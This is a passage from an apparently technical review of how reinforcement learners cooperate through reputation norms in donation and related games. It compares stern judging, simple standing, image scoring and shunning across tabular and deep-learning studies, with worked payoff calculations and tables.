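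The table also shows why reputations predict behaviour poorly while most agents are defecting. In a population of only defectors, stern judging gives about half of them a good reputation at any moment, because they refused to help someone with a bad one. An agent that helps partners with good reputations in this population is mostly helping defectors.

### Erratic partners

Defection is also an equilibrium under a norm that could sustain cooperation. Learners often end up there instead of at the cooperative equilibrium partly because of how they behave at the start of training, when their Q-values contain little information and their actions are close to random.

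Suppose every partner helps half the time, regardless of reputation. With a benefit of 5, an agent receives an average of 2.5 points per encounter whatever it does, and keeps one more point if it refuses to help. Because a good reputation doesn't yet bring more help, the agent learns to refuse, which is the correct response to these partners. The other nine agents learn the same thing at the same time, and then none of them rewards a good reputation.

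Anastassacos and colleagues give a similar explanation. Q-learning values each action as if the other agents will keep behaving as they do now, but their behavior early in training is a poor guide to the strategies they might settle on. An agent that could foresee its partners becoming discriminators would have a reason to build a good reputation in advance, but a Q-learner cannot represent that possibility.

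### Two meanings of "good"

The agents also have to agree on which reputation deserves help. Stern judging doesn't favour either label, because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout its table leaves the rule unchanged. Image scoring and simple standing don't have this symmetry.

A population can cooperate just as well if its agents reverse the discriminator strategy, helping bad partners and refusing good ones. Under stern judging, both actions give an agent a bad reputation, so everyone ends up bad and everyone helps everyone else. Each agent earns 4 points per encounter, as it would in a population of discriminators.

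Cooperation falls when some agents follow one convention and some the other. Discriminators always have good reputations and mirror discriminators always have bad ones, and each type helps only its own members. In an evenly split population of ten, four of an agent's nine possible partners are of its own type, so the cooperation rate is only 44%.

Such a split also weakens the incentive to cooperate at all. Let *d* be the share of discriminators and *m* the share of mirror discriminators. A good reputation attracts help from the discriminators but costs the agent the help of the mirror discriminators, so the value of helping a good partner minus the value of refusing is

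$$\gamma b\,(d - m) - c.$$

For a bad partner, *d* and *m* are swapped. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ close to 1, neither helping good partners nor helping bad ones benefits the helper unless one group is larger than the other by about 20% of the population. If the difference is smaller, every agent does best by refusing everyone, even if the population has no defectors yet.

This makes the start of training even harder. Agents with nearly blank tables have no reason to favour one convention over the other, and while the two are about equally common, their effects cancel out.

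### Help that arrives later

A learner also has to connect helping, which lowers its immediate payoff, with a benefit that arrives later from someone other than the agent it helped. Whether Q-learning can do this depends on what the agent observes.

In the model Anastassacos and colleagues set out, an agent's action depends on its own reputation and its partner's, which gives four situations and 16 possible strategies, but in their description of the training, the states are only the partners' reputations.

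If the agent doesn't see its own reputation, one-step Q-learning cannot credit an act of helping with the later benefit of the good reputation it earns. Suppose that all the other agents are discriminators. When the learner helps a good partner, it loses 1 point, and the update adds the discounted value of the next state, which is the reputation of the next partner. That partner is chosen at random, and its reputation doesn't depend on what the learner just did, so the update adds the same amount on average after helping as after refusing. The benefit of the learner's good reputation arrives in the next encounter, but the update credits it to whatever the learner does in that encounter, even if it refuses to help.

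Helping therefore looks exactly 1 point worse than refusing at any discount factor, even though it is worth almost 4 points more. A table like this has no stable cooperative solution, so the learner never acquires a lasting preference for helping. It may still help some of the time, because its Q-values can cycle and repeatedly switch it back to helping.

Adding the agent's own reputation to the state solves the problem in principle, because the table can then store separate values for having a good reputation and having a bad one. At *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value of a good reputation must be more than about 1.01 points higher than that of a bad one for the agent to prefer helping.

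How long that takes depends on the other agents. If they are all discriminators and *b* = 5, the difference approaches 5 and passes 1.01 after about 23 updates of each entry at a learning rate of 0.01. If only a quarter of them discriminate, it approaches 1.25 and needs about 165 updates to pass 1.01. The longer delay matters mainly because the other agents in this experiment are learning too, and may have become defectors by then.

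It's unclear which of the two descriptions matches the code that Anastassacos and colleagues ran. They report that their learners settled on discriminating when some partners were fixed discriminators, which is hard to explain if the learners couldn't see their own reputations. This suggests the fuller description is right, at least for those runs.

Deep reinforcement learners also have trouble assigning credit for delayed rewards. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call this the influence attribution problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. An action changes the agent's reputation, which changes how others treat it. Their reactions change other reputations in turn, and the effects reach the agent's own reward along many paths. Most learning methods estimate an action's value from the rewards that come after it, without tracing these paths, and those rewards depend on many other things.

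Lin and colleagues trained a single learner among agents with fixed strategies who judged others by versions of simple standing or stern judging. Donors could give any amount up to the full donation, and recipients then sent out a signal about the donor. In every setting where the best policy depended on the situation, three standard deep reinforcement learning methods for continuous actions learned constant policies, taking the same action whatever the partner's reputation.

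The most likely cause of this failure is the delay between cooperating and being rewarded for it, although continuous actions may also have made learning harder. Erratic partners and disagreement over labels cannot explain the failure, because the partners' strategies never changed and the population had already agreed on what its signals meant.

Lin and colleagues' method avoids the problem by calculating the effects of an action directly. The learner fits a model of how the others act and judge, using only public observations. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its behaviour would alter its reputation, then the others' responses and finally its reward. The learner reached 99% of the payoff of full cooperation. But it only had to adapt to an established population, so the result doesn't show that a group of such learners could establish cooperation.

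### Fixed discriminators

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies, both with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. In one, they replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always discriminate and trained these populations for 50,000 episodes, five times as long as before.

Cooperation rose sharply when fixed discriminators made up 20% of the population, and the same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. Most of the learners became discriminators too. The fixed agents had no such effect under the norm that gives everybody a bad reputation, because discriminators then never help anyone.

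The stag hunt calculation predicts this figure of 20%, because *c*/*b* is one fifth. In a group of ten, a learner with one fixed discriminator among its nine possible partners gains about 0.55 points in discounted future help by keeping a good reputation, which is less than the cost of helping, which is 1. With two, it gains 1.10 points, so two or more discriminators give it a net incentive to help even if all the other learners defect. If this explanation is right, discriminators should need to make up only about 10% of the population when the benefit is 10, but about half when it is 2.

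Fixed agents also determine what the reputation labels mean. A mirror discriminator always has a bad reputation and never gets help from them, and Anastassacos and colleagues found that this strategy had disappeared by the end of training. Unconditional helpers did not take over either, because under stern judging an agent loses its good reputation by helping a partner with a bad one.

Whether 20% is a lot depends on the system. Anastassacos and colleagues note that adding software agents to a virtual environment may take few resources, but a decentralised system may have no way to guarantee a fixed number of them.

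### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

The other remedy was an intrinsic reward that Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection. In addition to its payoff from the real encounter, *U*, each agent receives credit for the payoff *S* that its policy would earn against a copy of itself:

$$R = \alpha U + (1 - \alpha) S.$$

The paper uses α inconsistently. In the formula, a higher α gives more weight to the real payoff and so means less introspection, but in the discussion of the results, a higher α means more introspection, and the intrinsic reward outweighs everything else at the maximum, α = 1.

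The results fit the discussion better than the formula. Under the formula, agents at α = 1 are ordinary Q-learners, which hardly cooperated at all when the benefit was 5, but cooperation at α = 1 was close to 50%. The experiments therefore probably used α as the weight on introspection. The paper also gives two values for the best α, 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

Introspection makes helping immediately rewarding. Let *w* be the weight on the agent's imagined encounter with a copy of itself, which does whatever the agent does. If the agent helps, it loses *c* in both encounters and receives *b* from its copy, so its reward changes by *wb* − *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, this is positive for any *w* above 0.2, and at *w* = 0.6 the agent gains 2 points by helping even if all its real partners defect. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the effect to a population in which cooperators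 are more likely to meet other cooperators.

The copy doesn't always repeat the agent's last action, because in the imagined encounter it responds to the agent's own reputation instead of the real partner's. Part of the intrinsic reward is therefore unrelated to the agent's current action, which may be why cooperation declined again when that reward had a very high weight.

Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. At a setting of 0.6, agents used conditional strategies almost 90% of the time, but they sometimes split into discriminators and mirror discriminators. The intrinsic reward favours helping but not either label, so it cannot resolve that disagreement.

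Combining the two remedies worked much better than introspection alone. With α = 0.6, fixed discriminators had to make up only 5% of the population to guarantee at least 90% cooperation. This share is much smaller than 20%, presumably because the fixed agents no longer had to make helping profitable and only had to favour one of two labels over the other. The population must have been larger than ten, since 5% of ten is less than one agent, but the paper doesn't give its size.

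Fixed discriminators leave the learners selfish and give them better partners. Introspection changes the learners' rewards, so the cooperation it produces is not evidence that a selfish agent gains overall from earning a good reputation. Neither remedy was enough by itself when agents also had to learn how to judge each other.

### Learners that escaped defection

Geng and colleagues obtained a much more optimistic result. Their tabular Q-learners could reach each of the leading eight strategies without intrinsic reward or fixed discriminators in the population, even though their Q-values initially favoured defection in every situation.

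The supplement does not list the settings for these runs. The settings that Geng and colleagues give for their image-scoring simulation are a reasonable reference, since it used the same kind of learner. The table compares them with the fixed-norm experiment.

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 100 |
| What an agent observes | Described in two ways | Own and partner's reputation |
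| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Exploration | Constant at 10% | Falls from 100% to 1% |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Updates | From the experiences of the latest episode | From averages over batches of 64 encounters |

If these settings also apply to the leading eight, agents "starting from defection" have tables that favour defection but act at random at first, because the exploration rate starts at 100%. Their preference for defection shows only gradually as exploration falls.

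Random behaviour at the start lets agents try every action in every situation, but it does not by itself make cooperation easier to learn. As long as partners ignore reputations, agents that estimate payoffs accurately will prefer to refuse. Even if all partners preferred to discriminate, helping a good one would not yield a higher payoff than refusing at *b* = 5 until the exploration rate fell below about 80%.

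Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to sampling noise. An agent updates its Q-values from a limited number of encounters, which may by chance include unusually good outcomes after helping or unusually bad ones after refusing. If enough agents come to favour helping at about the same time, the population crosses the tipping point, after which the incentives favour cooperation. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) had already described how learning from finite batches makes agents fluctuate around the path that noise-free learning would take.

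Averaging over more encounters makes these fluctuations smaller, in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Fluctuations are about twice as large for agents that update from 16 encounters at a time as for agents that update from 64.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea by varying the batch size in a one-shot stag hunt. Two players who cooperated got 4 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 2. All agents initially preferred defection. They moved to cooperation quickly with small batches but kept defecting with large ones.

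Batch size has a strong effect because the rate of switching falls exponentially as the batch grows. If a population leaves defection about once every 100 updates, doubling the batch would reduce this to about once every 10,000, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

Noise can also push a population out of cooperation, so it helps only if escapes from defection are more common than relapses. Geng and colleagues show that, if exploration is rare, escapes are more common when cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In their stag hunt, cooperating against such a partner earns 2 points on average and defecting earns 1.5. The batch-size exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times that for leaving defection, so relapses are extremely rare.

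By the same test, noise should also favour cooperation under stern judging, because at *b* = 5, in a population of half discriminators and half defectors, a discriminator earns 1.83 points and a defector 0.83. Yet the learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study kept defecting at that benefit. For noise to produce cooperation, the fluctuations must also be large enough to push the population past the tipping point before training ends.

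The higher learning rate in Geng and colleagues' simulations probably contributed to this. When agents mostly refuse to help, even a batch of 64 experiences often contains at most one example of helping in a particular situation, so averaging over the batch hardly smooths the estimated value of helping. The estimate's fluctuations then grow roughly with the square root of the learning rate, so at the same exploration rate they would be about three times as large with a learning rate of 0.1 as with 0.01.

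The evidence that noise explains the results on reputation is indirect, because Geng and colleagues varied the batch size only in the stag hunt, which has no reputations. In a separate public goods game on networks, agents who belonged to fewer groups, and so had fewer encounters per batch, began to cooperate sooner. That fits the explanation, though belonging to fewer groups could also have affected cooperation in other ways.

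The exploration schedule may also have helped cooperation. While everybody acts at random, an agent that refuses gets an average of 2.5 points per encounter at *b* = 5, and with a discount factor of 0.999 its Q-values rise towards 2,500. In a population of defectors that explore only 1% of the time, the correct values are around 25. As exploration falls, helping can look better for a while because agents rarely update their estimate of its value, as in Geng and colleagues' donation games without scores. This happens to all the agents over the same period, so many might start helping at the same time, which is what a population needs to cross the tipping point. Geng and colleagues did not test for this effect in their simulations with reputations. A constant exploration rate would not produce such a long decline in the Q-values.

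*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) challenges the pessimistic result more directly. In its experiments, 500 tabular Q-learners observed both their own reputation and their partner's. Under stern judging, they learned to discriminate and reached the cooperative equilibrium. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, and cooperation rose rapidly once there were enough discriminators, as expected in a stag hunt.

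Chiva Gil also compared several versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging, at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8. Noisier updates made it easier to reach the tipping point, which supports Geng and colleagues' explanation. Algorithms that effectively learn faster about actions they take more often also did better. With such an algorithm, a defector's estimate for refusing falls faster than its estimate for helping, so this result is compatible with the idea that outdated estimates help agents escape defection.

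These results make it likely that Q-learning can find cooperation under stern judging, but they don't establish why Anastassacos and colleagues' agents failed to, because the experiments differ in too many respects. Chiva Gil names both the algorithm and the state representation as crucial, but compares cooperation rates only across norms and algorithms. The most informative test would be to run the original ten-learner experiment twice, changing only whether each agent's table includes its own reputation.

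## Which norms for judging others let learners cooperate

Smit and Santos used tabular Q-learners to compare a much wider range of norms than stern judging alone. They also asked whether the norms that produce cooperation spread its benefits fairly.

Their agents belong to two groups, a majority and a minority. Platforms such as Airbnb, where hosts see a guest's rating and profile picture together, inspired this setup. A norm has one rule for judging encounters within a group and one for encounters between groups, and the two can differ. Each rule is a table with four binary entries, so there are 16 possible rules and 16 × 16 = 256 possible norms.

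### The learners

Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. In each interaction, a random donor met a random recipient and saw only whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad and whether the recipient belonged to the donor's own group. Each agent therefore had eight Q-values, one for helping and one for not helping in each of four situations. The learning rate and exploration rate were both 0.1. Intended help failed 1% of the time, and observers recorded the wrong reputation 1% of the time. Each run lasted 250,000 interactions, so each agent was a donor about 5,000 times and a recipient about 5,000 times. Smit and Santos ran each simulation with 50 random seeds.

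These agents don't see their own reputation, which would prevent ordinary one-step Q-learning from crediting help with its later reward. Smit and Santos avoid this problem by crediting each donation to the recipient's own last act as a donor. With *a* equal to 1 if the donor helps and 0 if it refuses, the Q-values of the donor's current act and the recipient's last act change as follows:

$$Q_{\text{donor}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{donor}} - \alpha\,a\,c$$

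$$Q_{\text{recipient's last act}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{recipient's last act}} + \alpha\,a\,b$$

Suppose that *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, and an agent with an empty table helps a good partner. The Q-value for that action falls to −0.1. If somebody then helps the agent before it next acts as a donor, the same Q-value rises to 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.91.

This works because an agent's reputation changes only when it acts as a donor, so what it receives before it next acts as a donor depends on how observers judged its last action. Agents are donors and recipients equally often, so each Q-value settles near half the difference between the expected benefit and the cost. If everyone else discriminates, helping a good partner is worth about (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and refusing is worth 0. There is no discount factor, so helping a good partner is worth more than refusing whenever *b* > *c*. For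 Geng and colleagues' tabular learners, the discount factor must also be high enough.

Smit and Santos measured cooperation and fairness. Cooperation is the probability that the donor helps in a randomly chosen interaction. Fairness is the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so it is 1 if both groups earn the same and 0 if one of them earns nothing. Fairness has to be read together with cooperation, because a population in which nobody helps anybody counts as perfectly fair.

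### Which norms are stable

Smit and Santos first worked out which norms could sustain cooperation in evolving populations. They combined each of the 256 norms with 16 possible strategies for the majority and 16 for the minority, which gave 65,536 combinations. For each combination, they let reputations settle and then checked whether a mutant in either group could earn more than the rest of its group. The benefit was 5, the cost was 1, and the majority made up 90% of the population.

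The majority largely determines the outcome. It can cooperate while the minority defects, but if the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members. This is because a minority member meets its own group in only one interaction in ten. If only that group rewards a good reputation, the reputation is worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of helping. For a majority member, it is worth up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

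The four norms that did best on both measures use stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either rule between groups. All four can sustain about 97% cooperation with equal payoffs, so a norm can treat outsiders differently and still produce a fair result.

The rule for encounters within groups matters more, because 82% of encounters happen within groups. With stern judging within groups, cooperation stayed at 96.5% when shunning was the rule between groups, and at 87.5% when image scoring was. With image scoring within groups, cooperation fell to zero under every rule for encounters between groups, because discriminating is not stable under image scoring. Smit and Santos point out that image scoring between groups could still be useful where agents can't easily look up outsiders' reputations.

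Shunning supports much more cooperation when combined with another rule. When it applies to every encounter, only 33% of acts are cooperative, because few agents regain a good reputation. If stern judging replaces it for encounters between groups, cooperation rises to 85%. About one in ten of a majority member's acts then offers a chance to recover a good reputation, which is enough for most of the majority to keep one.

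### High cooperation with unequal payoffs

The combination of stern judging within groups and image scoring between them shows how a biased norm can produce a lot of cooperation and unequal payoffs. In its most cooperative stable state, the groups behave very differently:

- Majority members discriminate among themselves.
- Majority members help everyone in the minority. Image scoring gives them a good reputation for this, which they need in order to get help from their own group.
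- Minority members help nobody. The majority helps them whatever their reputation, so they gain almost nothing by having a good one.

Smit and Santos's appendix lists the majority's two strategies the other way round, but its figures for cooperation and fairness match only this arrangement.

| Donor → recipient | Share of encounters | Chance of help |
|---|---|---|
| Majority → majority | 81% | 97% |
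| Majority → minority | 9% | 99% |
| Minority → majority | 9% | 0% |
| Minority → minority | 1% | 0% |

Overall cooperation is 0.81 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.99, or 87.5%. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, a majority member who acts once as a donor and once as a recipient gains an average of 0.9 × 0.97 × 9 = 7.86 from its own group and loses 0.10 by donating to the minority, for a net payoff of 7.76. A minority member in the same two roles gains 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 = 8.91 and loses nothing. Fairness is 7.76/8.91, or 0.87, in the minority's favor.

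The inequality grows as the benefit shrinks. At *b* = 1.25 the same behaviour gives a fairness of only about 0.11, because majority members gain very little from helping each other while the minority still receives help for free. Smit and Santos found this pattern under several norms when they lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio from 5 to 1.25. Cooperation stayed the same because no agent had a reason to change strategy, but fairness changed drastically.

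Other biased norms favour the majority. Under one, stern judging applies within groups, and refusing to help an outsider always counts as good. Majority members then help only each other, and the minority is too small to sustain its own cooperation. Cooperation is still about 79%, but the minority earns nothing and fairness is zero. Smit and Santos also found stable states in which the majority helps only its own members and the minority always defects.

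### What the learners did

Smit and Santos then trained Q-learners with a benefit of 10, twice the value in the stability analysis. The table compares the averages over 50 runs with the evolutionary predictions for the same benefit.

| Within groups | Between groups | Cooperation, predicted | Cooperation, learners | Fairness, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97% | 65% | 0.91 |
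| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Shunning | Shunning | 33% | 12% | 0.92 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0% | 10% | 0.71 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 97% | 61% | 0.54 |
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 88% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 85% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 97% | 13% | 0.75 |

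Among the four norms that treat both groups alike, only stern judging produced much cooperation. Smit and Santos describe its results as close to the theoretical ideal, but this overstates the match, since cooperation fell from 97% to 65%. Exploration accounts for some of the fall, because discriminators that take the wrong action 5% of the time would help in about 88% of encounters under stern judging. The rest probably comes from runs that never reached cooperation, since the appendix describes stern judging as leading to high cooperation only "semi-consistently". In the successful runs, agents became discriminators or mirror discriminators.

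Simple standing did no better than image scoring, even though it ranks as high as stern judging in evolutionary theory. Exploration alone would produce about 5% cooperation, so a rate of 9% means nearly all the agents had learned to defect.

The fairness figures for the norms that failed are not very informative. Payoffs are low when almost nobody helps, and the minority has only five members, so chance differences have a large effect on the ratio.

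### Why strictness seems to matter

Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm. Their appendix suggests, more specifically, that cooperation depends on whether a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, as under stern judging and shunning, or good, as under simple standing and image scoring.

The appendix gives results for all 16 combinations of the four rules. Cooperation among learners was between 9% and 16% in the eight where helping a bad member of one's own group counts as good. It was between 46% and 72% in the eight where this counts as bad, except in the combination that uses shunning in both roles.

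A likely reason is that it is hard to learn whether to refuse bad partners. The table shows the value of the two actions towards a bad partner under Smit and Santos's update rule, if everyone else discriminates and nobody makes errors.

| Norm | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | −0.5 | 5 |
| Simple standing | 4.5 | 5 |
| Shunning | −0.5 | 0 |
| Image scoring | 4.5 | 0 |

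Under simple standing, refusing to help a bad partner is better than helping by only 0.5 points. Both actions earn a good reputation, so both Q-values move towards 10 when the agent receives help and towards 0 or −1 when it acts as a donor. With a learning rate of 0.1, each Q-value typically fluctuates by more than 1 point, so an agent will often rank the two actions wrongly and help bad partners. As more agents do this, those with bad reputations lose less help, and defection becomes more attractive.

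Shunning has the same gap of 0.5, but neither action brings any help afterwards, so the Q-values hardly fluctuate and the gap is much easier to detect. This may be why shunning worked fairly well within groups once another rule gave agents a way to recover their reputation. Under stern judging the gap is 5.5, which is large enough to detect despite the noise.

This explanation applies only once most agents already discriminate. Smit and Santos did not test it by changing the learning rate, though that would be easy to do.

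### Fairness among learners

Learners produced less fair outcomes than the theory predicts, especially under norms that judge the two groups differently. With stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, the theory predicts equal payoffs, but average fairness among learners was 0.54. The runs ended in three kinds of outcome, each about equally common.

Stern judging within groups and image scoring between them also gave a fairness of 0.54. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, report that this norm can lead to fair cooperation but that often only the majority benefits. In the stable state worked out above, the minority does better, so a designer who relied only on the stability analysis would expect the wrong group to be at a disadvantage.

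The minority's small size probably contributes to this. About 92% of a minority member's partners belong to the majority, so it acts as a donor towards its own group only about 400 times in a run, compared with about 4,500 times for a majority member. Majority members can learn to cooperate among themselves well before either group has learned how to treat the other.

### Starting values

The learners began with random Q-values. To test how much this mattered, Smit and Santos instead gave some of them the Q-values of a discriminator that ignores groups. When the benefit-to-cost ratio was lower, stern judging was less likely to lead to cooperation, and its success depended heavily on how many agents started this way. Fixed discriminators have a similar effect, but these agents could later learn to defect.

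A rough calculation suggests why the benefit matters so much. An agent with a random table has a one-in-four chance of starting as a discriminator towards its own group, and the same chance of starting as a mirror discriminator. Under stern judging, cooperating raises an agent's payoff only if one type outnumbers the other by more than *c*/*b* of the population. Among 45 agents, chance alone should produce a large enough difference in about a third of runs at *b* = 10, where the threshold is 10%, and in about one run in twenty at *b* = 5, where it is 20%. Because the agents keep learning, their starting types do not settle whether they end up cooperating.

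### Other tabular learners

Chiva Gil's results agree with this ranking except on simple standing, which led to cooperation just as stern judging did. The population collapsed into defection under image scoring, shunning and a norm that labels everyone bad. Simple standing was also among the leading eight norms under which Geng and colleagues' learners escaped defection.

So at least some Q-learners can learn to cooperate under simple standing. Chiva Gil's agents could see their own reputations and all belonged to one group. Geng and colleagues' learners probably had less noisy estimates by the end of training, if they averaged over batches and reduced exploration as in the image-scoring simulation. Either difference could explain why simple standing failed only in Smit and Santos's experiment.

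Stern judging still needs fewer discriminators than simple standing to tip the population into cooperation in Chiva Gil's experiments. This advantage must involve agents that choose to help bad partners, because discriminators and defectors do not, and the two norms therefore treat those two types identically. Stern judging takes away the good reputation of agents that help bad partners, which gives them a strong reason to become discriminators. Under simple standing, they would save only the cost of helping by switching.

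### Deep learners on a lattice

The ranking changes completely in an experiment by Ren, Li and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is mainly about a method for agents to learn how to judge each other, but an appendix tests the four fixed norms for comparison.

In their main setup, 400 deep learners sit on a square lattice, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent trains its own small neural network with PPO for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets *T*, the temptation. The appendix doesn't give the exploited cooperator's payoff, but it is −0.33 in the main experiments at these temptations. If the same value applies here, the game at *T* = 1.33 is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost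 ratio of about 4.

| Norm | Cooperation at *T* = 1.30 | *T* = 1.33 | *T* = 1.35 | *T* = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stern judging, the best norm for tabular learners, produced no cooperation. Image scoring did best when temptation was low. In the main text, Ren and colleagues say that predefined norms do not foster cooperation in this setting, which is too strong a summary of these figures.

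The most likely reason for the reversal is that an agent on the lattice chooses one action for all four neighbours. It cannot help the good ones and refuse the bad ones. Suppose that two of its neighbours are good and two are bad, which is typical at the start because initial reputations are random. If each neighbour judges the agent's action towards it separately, these are the numbers of good judgements the agent receives:

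| Norm | If it helps | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 4 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 4 | 2 |
| Shunning | 2 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 2 | 2 |

Under stern judging, the agent earns the same reputation whatever it does, so it has no reason to help. Image scoring gives it the strongest reason to help. Under shunning, helping rather than refusing at first improves the agent's reputation as much as it does under simple standing, but as more agents get bad reputations, helping earns fewer and fewer good judgements.

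It is also unclear whether these agents were selfish. In Ren and colleagues' own method, an agent's reward depends partly on its reputation, and they don't state in the appendix whether the fixed-norm tests kept this intrinsic reward. The tests probably did, because when Ren and colleagues removed it from their own method, cooperation was zero at *T* = 1.3 with a payoff of −0.3 for the exploited cooperator, even though agents could still see reputations. Image scoring would be unlikely to reach 80% cooperation in almost the same game without such a reward.

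The experiment is weak evidence about deep learning itself, because it also differs from the tabular studies in the network of contacts, the choice of actions and possibly the reward. Tabular learners that had to treat all their neighbours alike might well fail under stern judging too. But the result shows that a norm that relies on discrimination needs agents that can treat each partner separately.

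### Richer games

Researchers have rarely tested fixed norms in games where cooperation takes more than a single choice. A common game of this kind is the Coin Game, which two players play on a small grid. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) uses a version in which picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from the other player. Players cooperate by leaving those coins alone, giving up 1 point to spare the other player a loss of 2.

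Song and colleagues tested a version of their deep learners that uses stern judging, but only as a comparison in the donation game, where one learner plays against rule-based partners. Those partners raise their opinion of anyone who cooperates and lower it for anyone who defects, much as in image scoring, so the experiment doesn't test stern judging as a norm that a whole population shares. Song and colleagues left that version out of the experiments in which all agents learn together, including the Coin Game, because it needs a predefined norm and their own method doesn't.

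Applying a fixed norm to such a game is hard because a player that leaves a coin alone may be cooperating or may be too far away to reach it. An observer would have to judge a sequence of moves and consider what else the player could have done. The agents also have to learn to move around the grid while they are learning whom to help, so early defections may just be clumsy play.

To address these problems, Chiva Gil's 2026 paper proposes future work on norms that evaluate sequences of actions in context. The planned tests include the Coin Game and Cleanup, a game in which players must sometimes stop collecting apples to clean a shared river, or the apples stop growing. The paper reports results only for the simple game with one choice per encounter.

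## Agents that learn to judge as well as to act

In most of the experiments so far, the designer chose a norm and a central observer applied it. Without such an observer, agents have to assign reputations themselves, so they must learn how to judge as well as whom to help.

The game gives agents very little reason to learn to judge well. Helping or refusing eventually affects an agent's own payoff, while judging someone else's act earns it nothing, however good or bad the judgement. But reputations are informative only if most judges apply similar norms. If half of them approve of refusing a bad partner and half disapprove, a discriminator's reputation depends on who happened to judge it.

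### What a judge stands to gain

Suppose ten discriminators play a donation game in which both players act at once, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Reputations are public, and everyone's is good. A judge sees Ana help a partner with a good reputation but gives her a bad one.

Ana's next partner refuses her, so she loses 5 points and the partner saves 1. Ana helps this partner, which makes her reputation good again. The next partner is the judge one time in nine, so misjudging Ana gains the judge about 0.11 points on average and makes her lose 5. A learner would struggle to detect such a small incentive.

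*Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019) compares a reputation system to a public good. Everyone benefits from accurate reputations, but nobody has a personal stake in maintaining them, and wrong reports act like pollution.

They studied the problem in an evolving population of imitators, not reinforcement learners. Each individual had one of four ways of acting (discriminating, doing the reverse, always helping or always refusing) and one of the 16 second-order norms, making 64 combinations. After each encounter, the players judged each other, and their judgements became public reputations. The benefit of helping was five times its cost.

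Cooperation almost disappeared, reaching at most 7% of the level that the best top-down norm achieved, and only about 3% in populations of more than 50. In the long run, individuals who always refused to cooperate made up over 80% of the population. Cooperation remained below the top-down norm's level even when cooperating required much less sacrifice.

Defectors did not need to beat a good norm directly. In Xu and colleagues' model, discriminators can keep defectors out under four norms: stern judging, simple standing, image scoring and shunning. The collapse typically happens in three steps:

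1. Everyone discriminates and judges by stern judging, so defectors cannot spread.
2. A mutant appears that also discriminates but judges by a different norm. It earns practically the same as everyone else, so it can take over by luck. In a population of 50, the chance of this is one in 50.
3. If the new norm is one of the 12 that don't keep defectors out, defectors spread.

Imitation cannot prevent the second step, because individuals copy those who earn more, and the two types earn the same.

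Xu and colleagues restored some cooperation by limiting which norms individuals could adopt. The table shows cooperation as a share of the best top-down result.

| Norms allowed | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 85% |
| Stern judging, image scoring | 36% |
| Stern judging, shunning | 34% |
| Simple standing, shunning | 33% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 46% |
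| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 36% |

(Xu and colleagues list the pair of stern judging and shunning with "good" and "bad" swapped, which makes no difference to behaviour.)

Xu and colleagues suggest that norms work well together if their tables differ in few entries. That can't be the whole explanation, because stern judging differs from both simple standing and shunning in just one entry, yet it worked far better with simple standing than with shunning. It seems to matter more how often donors perform the act that the norms disagree about. Stern judging and simple standing disagree only about donors who help a bad recipient, which discriminators never do on purpose. Stern judging and shunning disagree about donors who refuse a bad recipient, which discriminators do every time they meet one.

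### Rating partners who never come back

Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the incentives of judges. Their single deep learner acted as a donor and also rated the donors who gave to it. It earned nothing directly for these ratings, but some of its partners gave more when their own reputation was high, so a good rating could make such a partner more generous the next time they met.

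When the same partners met repeatedly, the learner earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once, this fell to 79%, and the learner no longer gave donors different ratings, though it still considered reputations when deciding how much to give.

This failure probably had little to do with delayed rewards, because Lin and colleagues' method calculates how each rating affects later payoffs. They found that the training signal for ratings was five times weaker when partners never met again. A judge in a large population is in much the same position, since it rarely meets the agents it has judged.

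### Tabular learners that judge each other

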